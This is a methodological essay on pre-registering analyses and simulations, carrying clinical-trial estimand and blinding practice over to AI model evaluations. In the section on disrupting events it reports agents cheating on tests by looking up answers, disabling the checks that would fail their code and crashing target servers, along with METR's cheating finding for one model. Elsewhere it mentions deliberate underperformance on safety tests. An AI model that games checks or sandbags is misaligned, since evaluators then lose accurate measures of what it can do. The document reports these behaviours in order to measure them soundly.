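In the version of the trial that Nance and colleagues work through, the statisticians first counted every missing result as unsuppressed to get a complete set of outcomes. They then shuffled the treatment labels among the clinics. An independent statistician deleted some of the outcomes, using a rule that depended on clinic and patient characteristics and on the shuffled labels. The main statistician didn't know this rule, so she couldn't tailor the candidate methods to it. The team repeated the process 1,000 times.

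Each candidate first estimated the percentage of suppressed patients at each clinic, allowing for missing tests, and then compared the clinics. The team began with the first step. It required a false positive rate of at most 5% and intervals for the clinic percentages that contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

| Method for missing results | False positives | Coverage for clinic percentages |
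|---|---|---|
| Ignore patients without a result | 11% | 80% |
| TMLE with an ordinary regression | 8% | 83% |
| TMLE with a combination of prediction methods | 3% | 96% |

Only the last method passed, so the team kept it fixed and compared four ways of estimating the treatment effect. Each used either a short or a long list of options for adjusting for clinic characteristics, and one of two variance estimates. The short list gave false positive rates of 5% and 2%, and the long list gave 10% and 7%, probably because more options make it easier to fit random noise when there are only 28 clinics. The team chose the short list with the standard variance estimate, which had the 5% rate. The option with the 2% rate gives fewer false positives but is more likely to miss a real effect.

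These hypothetical percentages illustrate the selection rule but aren't evidence about the methods. Unlike the example, the actual trial's main analysis counted missing results as failures. It found suppression in 88% of patients at the supported clinics and 80% at the others. Balzer, Ruel and Havlir (2022) report in *Statistical Analysis Plan for Primary and Selected Secondary Health Endpoints* that they locked the trial's statistical analysis plan before unblinding, though they kept it private until November 2022.

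Shuffling the treatment labels only simulates data in which the treatment has no effect, so a team that also wants to compare the estimators' power has to add an artificial effect.

### Choosing among eight models in a drug safety study

Nance and colleagues found few published studies that used simulation this way, between collecting the data and estimating the effect. One they cite is *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* (Williamson, Wyss and colleagues, 2023), which compared the risk of sudden kidney injury in 21,343 people with osteoarthritis who had started taking either opioids or anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen.

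The researchers had selected 91 patient characteristics to adjust for, and the insurance and hospital records contained another 14,938 that they could use. They compared eight propensity score models by simulation, resampling real patients with their characteristics intact and generating treatments and outcomes with a known treatment effect. The best model performed slightly better than the second best, and both outperformed the other six on bias, mean squared error and coverage.

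In the real data, a simple comparison suggested that the anti-inflammatories raised the risk by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.0. After adjustment with the winning model, the estimate fell to 0.5 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 3.8, so it was no longer clear that the drugs did harm. Williamson and colleagues report only the winning model's result on the real data, so it's unclear how much the estimate depended on the choice among the eight.

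### Comparing whole study designs

Simulation can also help researchers decide what kind of study to run. Dang and colleagues added this as the seventh and final step in their version of the Roadmap. They suggest comparing designs on error rates, power, and practical consequences such as how long patients go without a better treatment. *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (2024) proposes a similar step for planning a late-stage trial before its data are available.

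Dang, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Case study of semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes*, tried this with oral semaglutide, a diabetes drug. A small trial, PIONEER 6, had suggested that the drug might prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but its result was inconclusive. A larger trial, SOUL, began in 2019 and was still running when the paper came out. Doctors in such trials must avoid prescribing other drugs of the same class to the placebo group, despite existing evidence that these drugs protect the heart.

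The researchers simulated three designs. The first was the one actually used, a small trial followed by a large one if the result was inconclusive. The second was a single large trial. The third was a hybrid that added patients from US insurance records to the small trial's control group and went on to a large trial only if the combined result was inconclusive.

Insured patients in the hybrid may differ from trial patients, so the estimator checks whether the two control groups have similar outcomes before combining them. It also compares their rates of bone fractures, which semaglutide shouldn't affect, so a gap in those rates suggests some other difference between the groups. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with unbiased records, then repeated this with varying amounts of bias in each direction.

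| Design | Coverage | Power | Patient-years without access to this class of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial, then large trial | 94.1% | 83.5% | 4,817 |
| Large trial only | 94.8% | 77.5% | 4,750 |
| Hybrid, unbiased records | 94.4% | 85.4% | 4,527 |
| Hybrid, records make the drug look worse | 94.3–94.8% | 82.5–83.4% | 4,855–5,012 |
| Hybrid, records make the drug look better | 92.9–94.2% | 83.4–86.0% | 4,356–4,850 |

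With unbiased records, the hybrid used 290 fewer patient-years than the first design, or about 6%. When the records made the drug look worse than it was, the hybrid used more patient-years because it led to more large trials. When the records made the drug look better than it was, the hybrid usually saved time, but its coverage could fall to 92.9%. With 1,000 simulations, the differences among the top three coverage figures could easily be due to chance, but 92.9% is about three standard errors below 95%. Combining the records with the trial without any check reduced coverage to as low as 12.3%.

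The simulation couldn't show which design was best, because nobody knew how biased the real records were. Dang and colleagues recommend none of the three designs and suggest first checking how well the insurance records capture heart attacks and other outcomes compared with a trial's own monitoring.

They also ran the hybrid analysis on the real data. PIONEER 6 alone gave a risk reduction of 1.30 percentage points (interval 0.00 to 2.60). Adding the insurance records gave a statistically significant reduction of 1.53 points (interval 0.30 to 2.75). But the comparison wasn't blinded. The team's preprint, *A Causal Roadmap for Hybrid Randomized and Real-World Data Designs* (2023), acknowledges that they already knew the trial's results when they planned the simulations and the analysis. Several of the authors also worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide. The study is a useful example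 of how to compare designs, but it's weaker evidence for the drug than the same result would be from a plan written before the results were known.

### Peeking, realism and steering

The more closely a simulation resembles the real data, the greater the risk that it reveals the drug's real effect. If a team trained its simulator on real drug use and real outcomes together, for example, the simulated patients would reproduce that effect, and anyone who analysed them would see it. Nance and colleagues reply that researchers can ease this concern by specifying the simulation in advance and sharing their code. Outsiders can then check which data went into the simulator. But shared code can't prove that nobody looked at the real comparison separately, especially if one person holds both the outcomes and the true treatment labels.

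The opposite problem is a simulation that isn't realistic enough. Nance and colleagues advise researchers to imitate the real data closely, but acknowledge that they don't discuss how to judge whether a simulation does so. Matching the number of clinics or the frequency of the outcome is fairly easy, but matching the reasons why results are missing is much harder because nobody knows them. In the HIV example, the independent statistician's rule used only recorded characteristics. If patients missed their tests for some unrecorded reason, even the winning method could be biased, and the simulation wouldn't have revealed it.

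Dang and colleagues also recommend simulating plausible cases in which an estimator's statistical assumptions fail. For assumptions that the data can't test, such as the absence of unrecorded causes, they rely on a separate sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

A simulation may also show that no candidate estimator works. In the diabetes study, there might be too few long-term users of the drug for any method to give a reliable answer. Nance and colleagues would then return to the earlier steps and change the question, perhaps to one about a shorter period of use. The team still hasn't seen the real effect, so it can't choose the new question to suit the result. The study will no longer answer the original question, but this is better than publishing an unreliable estimate.

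Finally, researchers can steer a simulation towards the method they prefer. With the semaglutide results, a researcher could easily make the hybrid look like the best design by reporting only the scenario with unbiased records, or like a waste of patients' time by reporting only the scenarios in which the records made the drug look worse. A researcher could also choose the performance measure after seeing the scores, or keep changing the simulated data until their preferred method scored best.

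The remedy is to pre-register the simulation as well. In both of Nance and colleagues' examples, the first version of the SAP sets out the simulation's design, and a later version adds the results and the chosen analysis. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for pre-registering simulation studies, and some researchers now publish a full protocol before they run one. Once the protocol is public, readers can check whether the results cover every scenario and method it lists, although a team could still try out the simulation privately before writing the protocol.

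## Stating what an AI evaluation is meant to estimate

The candidate estimators in a simulation must all share one estimand, so an AI team that wants to choose its analysis by simulation has to write down the estimand before it lists any methods. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to start with their purpose, because it shapes every later decision.

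### Adapting the five attributes

The five attributes of a trial estimand also apply to AI evaluations, with some changes. The table shows them for the first example, in which a team compares a new model with an old one on 200 cybersecurity questions.

| In a trial | In an AI evaluation | The cybersecurity team's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | System | The new model compared with the old one, each in a named version, with the same harness, prompt and limit of 20,000 tokens per question |
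| Population | Item population | All cybersecurity questions of this kind |
| Variable | Outcome per run | Whether the final answer matches the answer key |
| Intercurrent events | Disrupting events | Timeouts, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures; the team repeats any run that its own equipment interrupts |
| Population-level summary | Summary measure | The difference between the two average success rates |

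The system needs a long description because a model's name alone doesn't identify what the team is testing. The International Network's guide warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses it to save computing power. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and whether safeguards against misuse were on.

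Evaluators can't always test every model with identical settings. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, planned to use the same two settings for randomness on 16 models, but Anthropic's service accepted only one of the settings at a time and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither.

Using the same prompt for both models is not always desirable. It lets the team learn which model does better with that prompt, whereas tuning a prompt for each model lets the team learn what each can do when someone uses it well. The International Network accepts either approach, depending on the goal, but wants the scoring to be the same for every model.

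The outcome of each run also needs an exact definition. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the company's database in the correct final state and gives the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass this test without getting the customer's explicit consent, which the company's rules require. Their outcome therefore measures whether the agent completed the task, and a team interested in rule-following would need a different one.

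### These items, or all items like them

A score of 65% can describe a model's accuracy on the 200 questions in the test or on the much larger set of questions that someone could have written instead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as AI 800-3.

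The two quantities usually have nearly the same estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. A model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. The team runs it five times on each item and gets about 50%. If the team repeated the test on the same items, only the 20 unpredictable ones could change the score, but if it wrote 100 new items, the mix of easy and hard ones could change too.

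For N items with R runs each, the variance of the score is

- w / (NR) for these items, and
- (b + w/R) / N for the wider population.

Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, where p is the model's chance of solving an item in one run, and b is the variance of p across items. In the example, w is 0.05 and b is 0.20, so the standard error is 1.0 point for benchmark accuracy and 4.6 points for generalized accuracy. A team that treated its 500 runs as independent would get 2.2 points, which is wrong for both measures.

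Errors of about this size occur in real data. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For the typical model, pooling all the runs gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99. With the correct intervals for new problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. More runs would have helped little, because on average a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

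Keller and colleagues compared the two quantities for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). In NIST's summary of the GPQA-Diamond results, the estimates are similar, but the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

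The report recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each AI model's capability and each question's difficulty. The regression treats the questions as a sample from a wider population. When its assumptions fit, its estimates of generalized accuracy are similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions than averaging, though the team can check some of them against the data.

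The regression also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, but were more consistent when the same question was repeated. A team with money for more testing would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, and less from repeated runs.

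The quantity to estimate depends on the decision. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed items for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population when the items stand in for other tasks. A company choosing a model for its own security work won't ask it the 200 test questions, so it needs generalized accuracy even though it is comparing two models. The cybersecurity team's interval of −0.1 to 14.1 points was for this wider population. The team couldn't have calculated an interval for its fixed 200 items, because it ran each item only once and so can't tell how much each model's answers vary from run to run.

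Generalized accuracy has its own weakness, because evaluators rarely draw items at random from any population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the newest problems on a programming website, and they call the wider population an idealisation. A narrow interval for accuracy on "questions of this kind" is of little use unless evaluators can define which questions that includes.

### Runs that refuse, stall or cheat

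In an AI evaluation, refusals, timeouts, tool failures, exhausted budgets and cheating are like a patient stopping a drug in a clinical trial. The team has to decide in advance how to handle each.

Suppose a team gives two models 100 items each. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and refuses 20. Model B gets 66 right and 30 wrong, and refuses 4. The team then retries every refused item up to five times. Model A answers 16 of its 20 refused items, 8 correctly, and Model B answers all 4 of its refused items, 2 correctly.

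| What the team does with refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 60 of 100 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Excludes them | 60 of 80 (75%) | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Retries them | 68 of 100 (68%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Model B wins, Model A wins, or they tie, depending on how the analysis handles refusals. Counting refusals as failures, which matches the composite strategy in clinical trials, measures how often someone who asks once gets a correct answer. Retrying refusals but not wrong answers measures how often someone who persists after a refusal gets a correct answer.

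Excluding refusals shows how often each model is right when it answers. But the two percentages are based on different items, so Model A may look better only because it refused the hardest ones, much as the new blood pressure drug looked better without the patients who stopped taking it. The team could instead compare the models only on items that neither would refuse. This resembles the principal stratum strategy in trials, but AI evaluators can carry it out more reliably because they can give both models the same item many times.

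Some failures give no information about the model. Zhou and colleagues scored a program as a failure if it exceeded the time limit (7.3% of runs) or the memory limit (0.9%). But when five requests to GPT-4.1 returned no response, they treated the results as missing and dropped that problem for every model.

A tool failure can be a flaw in the evaluation or part of what it is meant to measure. If a search tool crashes because the evaluator's server is overloaded, the team will probably want to repeat the run. If the tool also crashes in everyday use, coping with crashes is part of the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately cause such faults, for example by making tools time out, and divide the agent's success rate with these faults by its normal rate.

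Whether a run fails by exhausting its budget depends on the limit the team set, so the definition of the system should include that limit. A result at 20,000 tokens doesn't show what the model would do with a million. *BudgetBench* (2026), which compares ways of managing an agent's memory, advises benchmark authors to rank these methods only at named budget levels.

Cheating is harder to handle because the run appears to succeed. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator built it. They searched the centre's old test records and found agents looking up answers online and disabling the checks that would have failed their code. On most of the benchmarks they examined, agents succeeded by cheating in well under 1% of records. On an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities,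 the figure was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These figures are lower bounds.

A newer case shows how much the rule can matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) defines this as the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

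| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Its usual rule at least prevented METR from picking the number it preferred, but a run the model passed by cheating doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating.

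### One success, average success or success every time

If each item is run several times, the team also has to choose a summary measure. In the table, p is again the chance of success in one run. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The team calculates an estimate for each item, then averages the estimates.

| Measure | True value for an item | Estimate from c successes in n runs |
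|---|---|---|
| Mean success | p | c / n |
| pass@k: at least one success in k runs | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| pass^k: success on all k runs | p^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

For example, a model solves an item in two of five runs, and the team wants to estimate pass@3. Of the ten possible sets of three runs, nine contain at least one success, so the estimate is 0.9. None contains three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0. Putting the observed success rate of 40% into the formula for the true value of pass@3 would give 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

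The measures can rank models differently. One model might solve the same half of the items on every run, while another has a 50% chance of solving each item on each run. Both have a mean success rate of 50%. With three runs, the first model scores 50% on both pass@3 and pass^3, while the second scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3.

Mean success suits decisions about ordinary use, where a person asks once and takes the answer. Pass@k suits cases where someone can try repeatedly and recognise a success, such as a programmer with automatic tests or an attacker trying to break into a server. Pass^k suits an agent that has to get the same kind of request right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service and found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of shopping tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally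 hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have been solving some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they measured partly by whether repeated runs agree. A report that gives only mean success would not show this.

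*Don't Pass@k* recommends ranking models by average success rather than pass@k, because average success gave more stable rankings from fewer runs in simulations and on mathematics competition problems. But a stable ranking does little to show what an attacker could achieve in many attempts, which can be hard to estimate from a small number of runs. If a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, ten runs will all fail about 90% of the time, yet an attacker with 500 attempts would succeed with a probability of over 99%. Ye shows that when k is much larger than the number of runs, the data can give a useful lower bound for pass@k but not a useful upper one.

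### Choosing a model and clearing a danger threshold

A customer who picks the slightly worse of two models usually loses little, whichever model it is. When a developer is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, a false alarm delays a useful product, but wrongly concluding that the model is safe could do more harm by giving attackers access to it.

The estimand also changes and now concerns one system and a fixed limit, for instance whether the model can complete more than 5% of a defined set of attacks within 100 attempts each. The system should have the tools and prompts that a capable attacker would use. If attackers might get around the safeguards, the team should measure the model with the safeguards off, because otherwise refusals will count as a lack of ability.

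Developers sometimes compare the new model with an older one that they consider safe, and a finding of no significant difference can then mislead. Suppose the old model completes 20 of 200 attack tasks (10%) and the new one 30 (15%), with 22 tasks that only the new model completes and 12 that only the old one does. By the formulas used earlier, the P value is 0.09 and the interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points. The developer could truthfully report no significant difference, although the new model may complete twice as many tasks as the old one. *BudgetBench* notes that an interval containing zero establishes neither equality nor equivalence.

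The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, as in a trial that aims to show a new drug is not worse than an old one. The developer sets a margin in advance, say 3 points, and may claim that the new model is no more dangerous only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the difference is below that margin. Here the limit is 9.8 points, so the claim fails. The 5% error rate now limits the chance of making the claim when the true difference is at least 3 points, and a small or noisy evaluation makes the claim harder to support instead of easier.

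Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this kind of test for experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm, with at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. The team that needed about 430 items to detect a 7-point gap with 80% power would need about 710 for 95% power. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also advise against strict corrections for multiple tests because these can hide real risks, though looser corrections will produce more false alarms.

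If n independent runs produce no harmful result, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a limit for errors by an automated evaluator. The evaluator made no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. This was acceptable because it was below a tolerance of 20% set beforehand, but it would be far too high for a serious harm.

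Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean results a safety claim needs. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts, which is feasible with existing benchmarks. Rare harms are much harder to assess. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as large.

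Kaur suggests using better attacks instead of more prompts. If a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. These percentages are invented, so a team would have to measure how well its own campaign separates dangerous models from safe ones.

These limits apply only to the tasks and methods in the test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what else must be true before a low score shows that a model is safe. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the real ones, and the evaluators must have thought of every important route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. The last assumption fails if the model deliberately underperforms. An error in any of these assumptions leads to false reassurance, and confidence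 intervals don't account for it. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if they can't.

A team may also have to make a threshold decision without a usable measurement. METR's own time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A team can name such fallback evidence in its plan and state what it will decide if that evidence is also inconclusive.

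## Keeping analysts blind when a model can be run at any time

A clinical trial's outcomes don't exist when statisticians start writing the analysis plan, and once they come in, concealed treatment assignments keep the statisticians from seeing which treatment is ahead. Evaluators of a released model have neither protection. The cybersecurity team could run its 200 questions on both models in an afternoon, find that dropping timeouts lowers the P value from 0.057 to 0.011, and then register a plan that drops them. The official run a week later would probably give similar results, because models often get the same result each time they attempt an item. The plan would be dated before the official run, but the team would have written it knowing the likely result.

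Researchers do register plans for models that are already public. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used locked pre-registrations to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on invented laws of physics. A lock makes later changes detectable, but it can't show that nobody tried the questions on these models beforehand. A team that has had earlier contact with the data can at least say so. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a pilot had already used one of its evaluations, and bases its pre-registered tests on eight others.

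To see a result early, an analyst needs the model, the items and a way to score the answers. Reliably withholding any one of these keeps the analyst blind.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose keeping analysts blind by choosing a model that has not yet been released. Their concern is with researchers who use language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify documents. These researchers can reword the prompt until they get the result they want, which is a form of *p-hacking* (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result).

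Under their protocol, the researcher finalises the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule that defines which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model is released, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover what happens if a developer launches a new family of models.

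Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true AI-written share is taken to be 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

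The study ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under 11 configurations. Some configurations nudged the model, for instance by suggesting that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Others only changed the randomness setting or sent ten items at once. A result counted as hacked if it exceeded the true value by at least 3 percentage points. The protocol succeeded if the same configuration stayed below that threshold on the next model released.

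| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% AI-written | 50% lower on day 2 |
| Threshold for a hacked result | 3% | 53% |
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that percentage | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Failed to carry over in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

Thomas and colleagues followed their own protocol for the last row. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the preceding model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20.

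The thresholds are lenient. With 100 food diaries, a model that guessed would score 53% or more about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 59%, which only two of the 44 hacked results reached. Many of the "hacks" may therefore be noise, which would usually disappear on the next model anyway. The published results fit this explanation. Of all 184 usable food-diary results, 24% crossed the threshold, and configurations that had crossed it on one model did so again on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. The 72.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the protocol would cope with a manipulation that works on most models.

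The peer reviews give some idea of that. Only 12% of usable results in them crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacked ones carried over. Sending reviews in batches of ten produced false "AI" labels on three consecutive releases, at a rate that reached 13% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who registers whichever configuration has the highest score on the current model, or has hacked the most models so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed to carry over. Within a single developer's models, the figure was at least 50%, though this was based on few cases. They then resampled the food diaries to create real effects of known size. These effects were confirmed on the next model about as often as in a repeat measurement with the same model, so the protocol didn't noticeably reduce power.

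The main drawback is having to wait for a new model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible one. A team interested in one developer would wait longer, since Google's four eligible models came out one to three months apart. Waiting without committing to a plan offers little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked, which registries can only partly prevent.

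The evidence covers two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and both used the model as a tool to measure something else. The protocol carries over most directly to AI judges, since a team can commit to using the next eligible model as its judge. It also suits an outside team that wants to know whether a developer's next model will beat the current one. It doesn't help a regulator who has to decide about a model released last week, and it doesn't blind a developer that is already running its next model internally.

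The protocol also lets analysts see the older model's scores in a comparison. Suppose the older model scores 58% with one prompt and 52% with another. Registering the second prompt may add 6 points to the new model's apparent improvement, even before anyone has seen the new model. The team should therefore choose the prompt without looking at the older model's scores, or by a rule that treats both models alike.

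### Withholding the items, the access or the scores

Teams that can't wait for a new model have other options, each of which leaves somebody able to look.

| Arrangement | What it hides | From whom | Who could still look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the next model | The model | Everyone outside the developer | The developer |
| Sequestered items | The questions and answer key | Developers and the public | Whoever supplies or holds the items |
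| Plan written before access | The model | Outside evaluators | The developer |
| Separate team holding the scores | The results | The analysts | The team that runs the models |
| Masked model names | Which model gave which answer | Scorers or analysts | Whoever holds the key |

*Sequestered* items are ones that a trusted organisation keeps secret. NIST began a programme of this kind in 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that is inaccessible to others, and model providers submit models. NIST scores all the models with the same metrics and publishes the results by name, with measures of uncertainty. The programme launched with results from one model on three tests, which the *AITE Overview* lists as 641 trials on controlling quantum devices, 10,000 on curating human genome data and 3,000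 on recognising public safety events in images. Each test has its own metric and test plan.

NIST mainly aims to keep test data out of training data, but the arrangement also prevents a developer from trying different analyses on the items before the official test. NIST itself can still see everything, and a data provider that keeps a copy of its data could run public models on it. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that models may perform differently on new tasks than on these few.

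Evaluators also have to send private items to the models they test. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. The requests went to outside model providers through connections configured not to retain data, so keeping them secret depended partly on those providers. Keeping the items private also prevents outsiders from testing new models on them.

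If a developer controls access to an unreleased model, outside evaluators can finish their plan before they get access. Readers then need to know both when the evaluators froze the plan and when access began. But the developer may already have run the same tests and could steer the evaluators towards an analysis that suits it. Readers may also not be able to learn the terms of access. The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents about it. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the framework requires evaluators to fix their analysis first.

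A team can also separate the people who see the results from those who choose the analysis, much as clinical trials do with a monitoring committee. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends that in psychology a data manager disguise the data and someone else plan the analysis. The STAR physics collaboration had a stricter rule, described in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019). Experts who needed the unblinded data to calibrate the instruments could not take part in the blind analyses.

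In an AI evaluation, one group would run the models and store the scores, and another would write the analysis plan. The analysts stay blind only if they can't recreate the scores, so they must lack access to either the items or the models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows how roles can overlap. Its raters scored 620 answers with the model names removed, but each rater had collected those answers from the ten models and might have remembered some of them.

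### Masking model names

Masking is most useful when people or AI judges score open-ended answers. People's opinions of a model can depend on its reputation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists compared two AI systems using transcripts with standardised formatting, without knowing the hypothesis, which system produced each transcript, or which transcripts formed a pair. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) gave its AI judges only anonymous labels and revealed the names after all grading was complete.

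It is less clear how much AI judges respond to a name alone. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score the same answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers 1.56 points higher when it knew the name, but that comparison used nine answers and was one of many tests. On factual questions, one of 18 comparisons had a P value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce if names made no difference. Masking names is still a reasonable precaution because it takes little effort.

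Masking can fail through simple arithmetic. Suppose an analyst may see only the pooled score of two models that answered the same number of items. The pooled score is 52.5%, and the analyst knows that the old model scores 50%. The new model's score must be

2 × 52.5 − 50 = 55%.

If the old model's score varies by a point from one run to the next, the deduced score will be off by about a point, too little to hide a 5-point gap. Clinical trials are less vulnerable because the patients taking the old drug are new to the trial, so nobody knows their success rate in advance, but an AI evaluator can know almost exactly how the old model does on the same items.

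Results for individual items reveal even more. If an analyst has two columns of right and wrong answers labelled A and B, and also has last month's results for the old model, the column that matches those results more closely is probably the old model's. Randomly swapping A and B within each item would hide the difference between the columns, but the analyst could still subtract the old model's earlier score from the pooled total to estimate the new model's score. The data manager therefore has to withhold the total or use items on which the analysts haven't seen and can't obtain the old model's results.

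Writing style can also identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was 91.4% when the researchers told the models to write in plain text without formatting, and it stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers. The classifier was 59.8% accurate at telling apart four sizes of the same model, compared with 25% for guessing, so a new model may be harder to distinguish from a close relative than from a competitor's model. The classifier learned from 10,000 examples per model, and a human scorer would probably do worse.

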